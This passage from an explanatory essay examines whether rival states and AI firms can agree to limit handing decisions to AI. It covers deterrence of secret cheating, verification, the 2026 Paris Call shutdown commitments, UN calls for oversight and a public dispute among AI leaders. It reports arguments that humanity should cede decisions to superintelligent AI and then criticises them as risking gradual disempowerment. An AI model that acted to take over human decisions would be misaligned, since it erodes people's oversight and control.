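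Maas doesn't expect restraint on AI to be easy. The technologies that states abandoned on their own often took a long time to develop with nothing to sell in the meantime, belonged to a single institution, or faced public aversion. AI already earns money, and many companies build it. Public aversion may have grown since he wrote in 2022. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. But people who object to a data centre's noise and electricity use may not mind an AI system deciding their insurance claims.

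### Why cheating could pay

Any agreement not to delegate has to survive the temptation to break it secretly. Let *G* be what a state gains if it cheats and nobody notices, *L* what it loses if the others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. Cheating pays on average if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, so inspections deter it only if

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a group would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need to catch cheaters more than half the time to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch them more than 90 percent of the time. If secretly automating an army could win a war outright, hardly any penalty or inspection would be enough. Agreements are therefore most likely to fail where the argument that groups must delegate to AI is strongest.

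Delegation is also unusually hard to inspect. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same drone may wait for a person's approval or fire without it, and a software update could switch it between the two during a crisis. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme after signing it.

States could probably verify a limit on training AI models more easily than a promise to keep people in charge, because training the most advanced models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips that only a few firms can make. Within a country, a regulator can demand a firm's records and fine it, which makes *p* and *L* much larger. So the premise that rivals can't agree to hold out is weakest for firms under one government and strongest for hostile armies.

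### The declarations of 2026

Governments made several attempts at agreement in the autumn of 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and for a possible international oversight body. That month the heads of major AI firms also asked the United Nations to set controls on their technology (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Their request fits the idea that each firm would accept limits that also bound its rivals, but making it required little of them.

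On 9 November, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris, known as the Paris Call. The developers that signed it commit to building in ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also agree to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The published text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as weak.

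The declaration has serious gaps for anyone who hopes to hold out by agreement. It doesn't include the two countries that lead in AI, so it is a little like a pact among foragers that leaves out the farmers whose advance they fear. It also doesn't specify which decisions people must keep. A company could test its models, report every incident, have a working off switch and still sell systems that make all of a customer's decisions.

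Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A framework that included the United States and China would be a much better test of whether rivals can agree.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

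In the same month, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

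Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing much about what they build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei.

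Most of the reasons Mills's report gives for handing decisions over to AI are unrelated to competition. Supporters argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that the cars are safer. Someone who delegates for that reason does so willingly, even if others later have no choice but to follow.

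Amodei did argue from competition once, when he told CBS in February that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. This applies the argument for compulsory delegation to armies, and it holds only if no enforceable agreement keeps the adversaries from deploying such weapons.

The executives disagree more about words than about products. As Amodei noted, all their companies are building systems that automate increasingly complex work. His distinction between governing a task and completing it is reasonable for a single task, but many such tasks could still add up to gradual disempowerment. Legislators could guard against this by naming the decisions that people must keep, such as sending someone to prison or starting a war, while officials still have the experience to make them.
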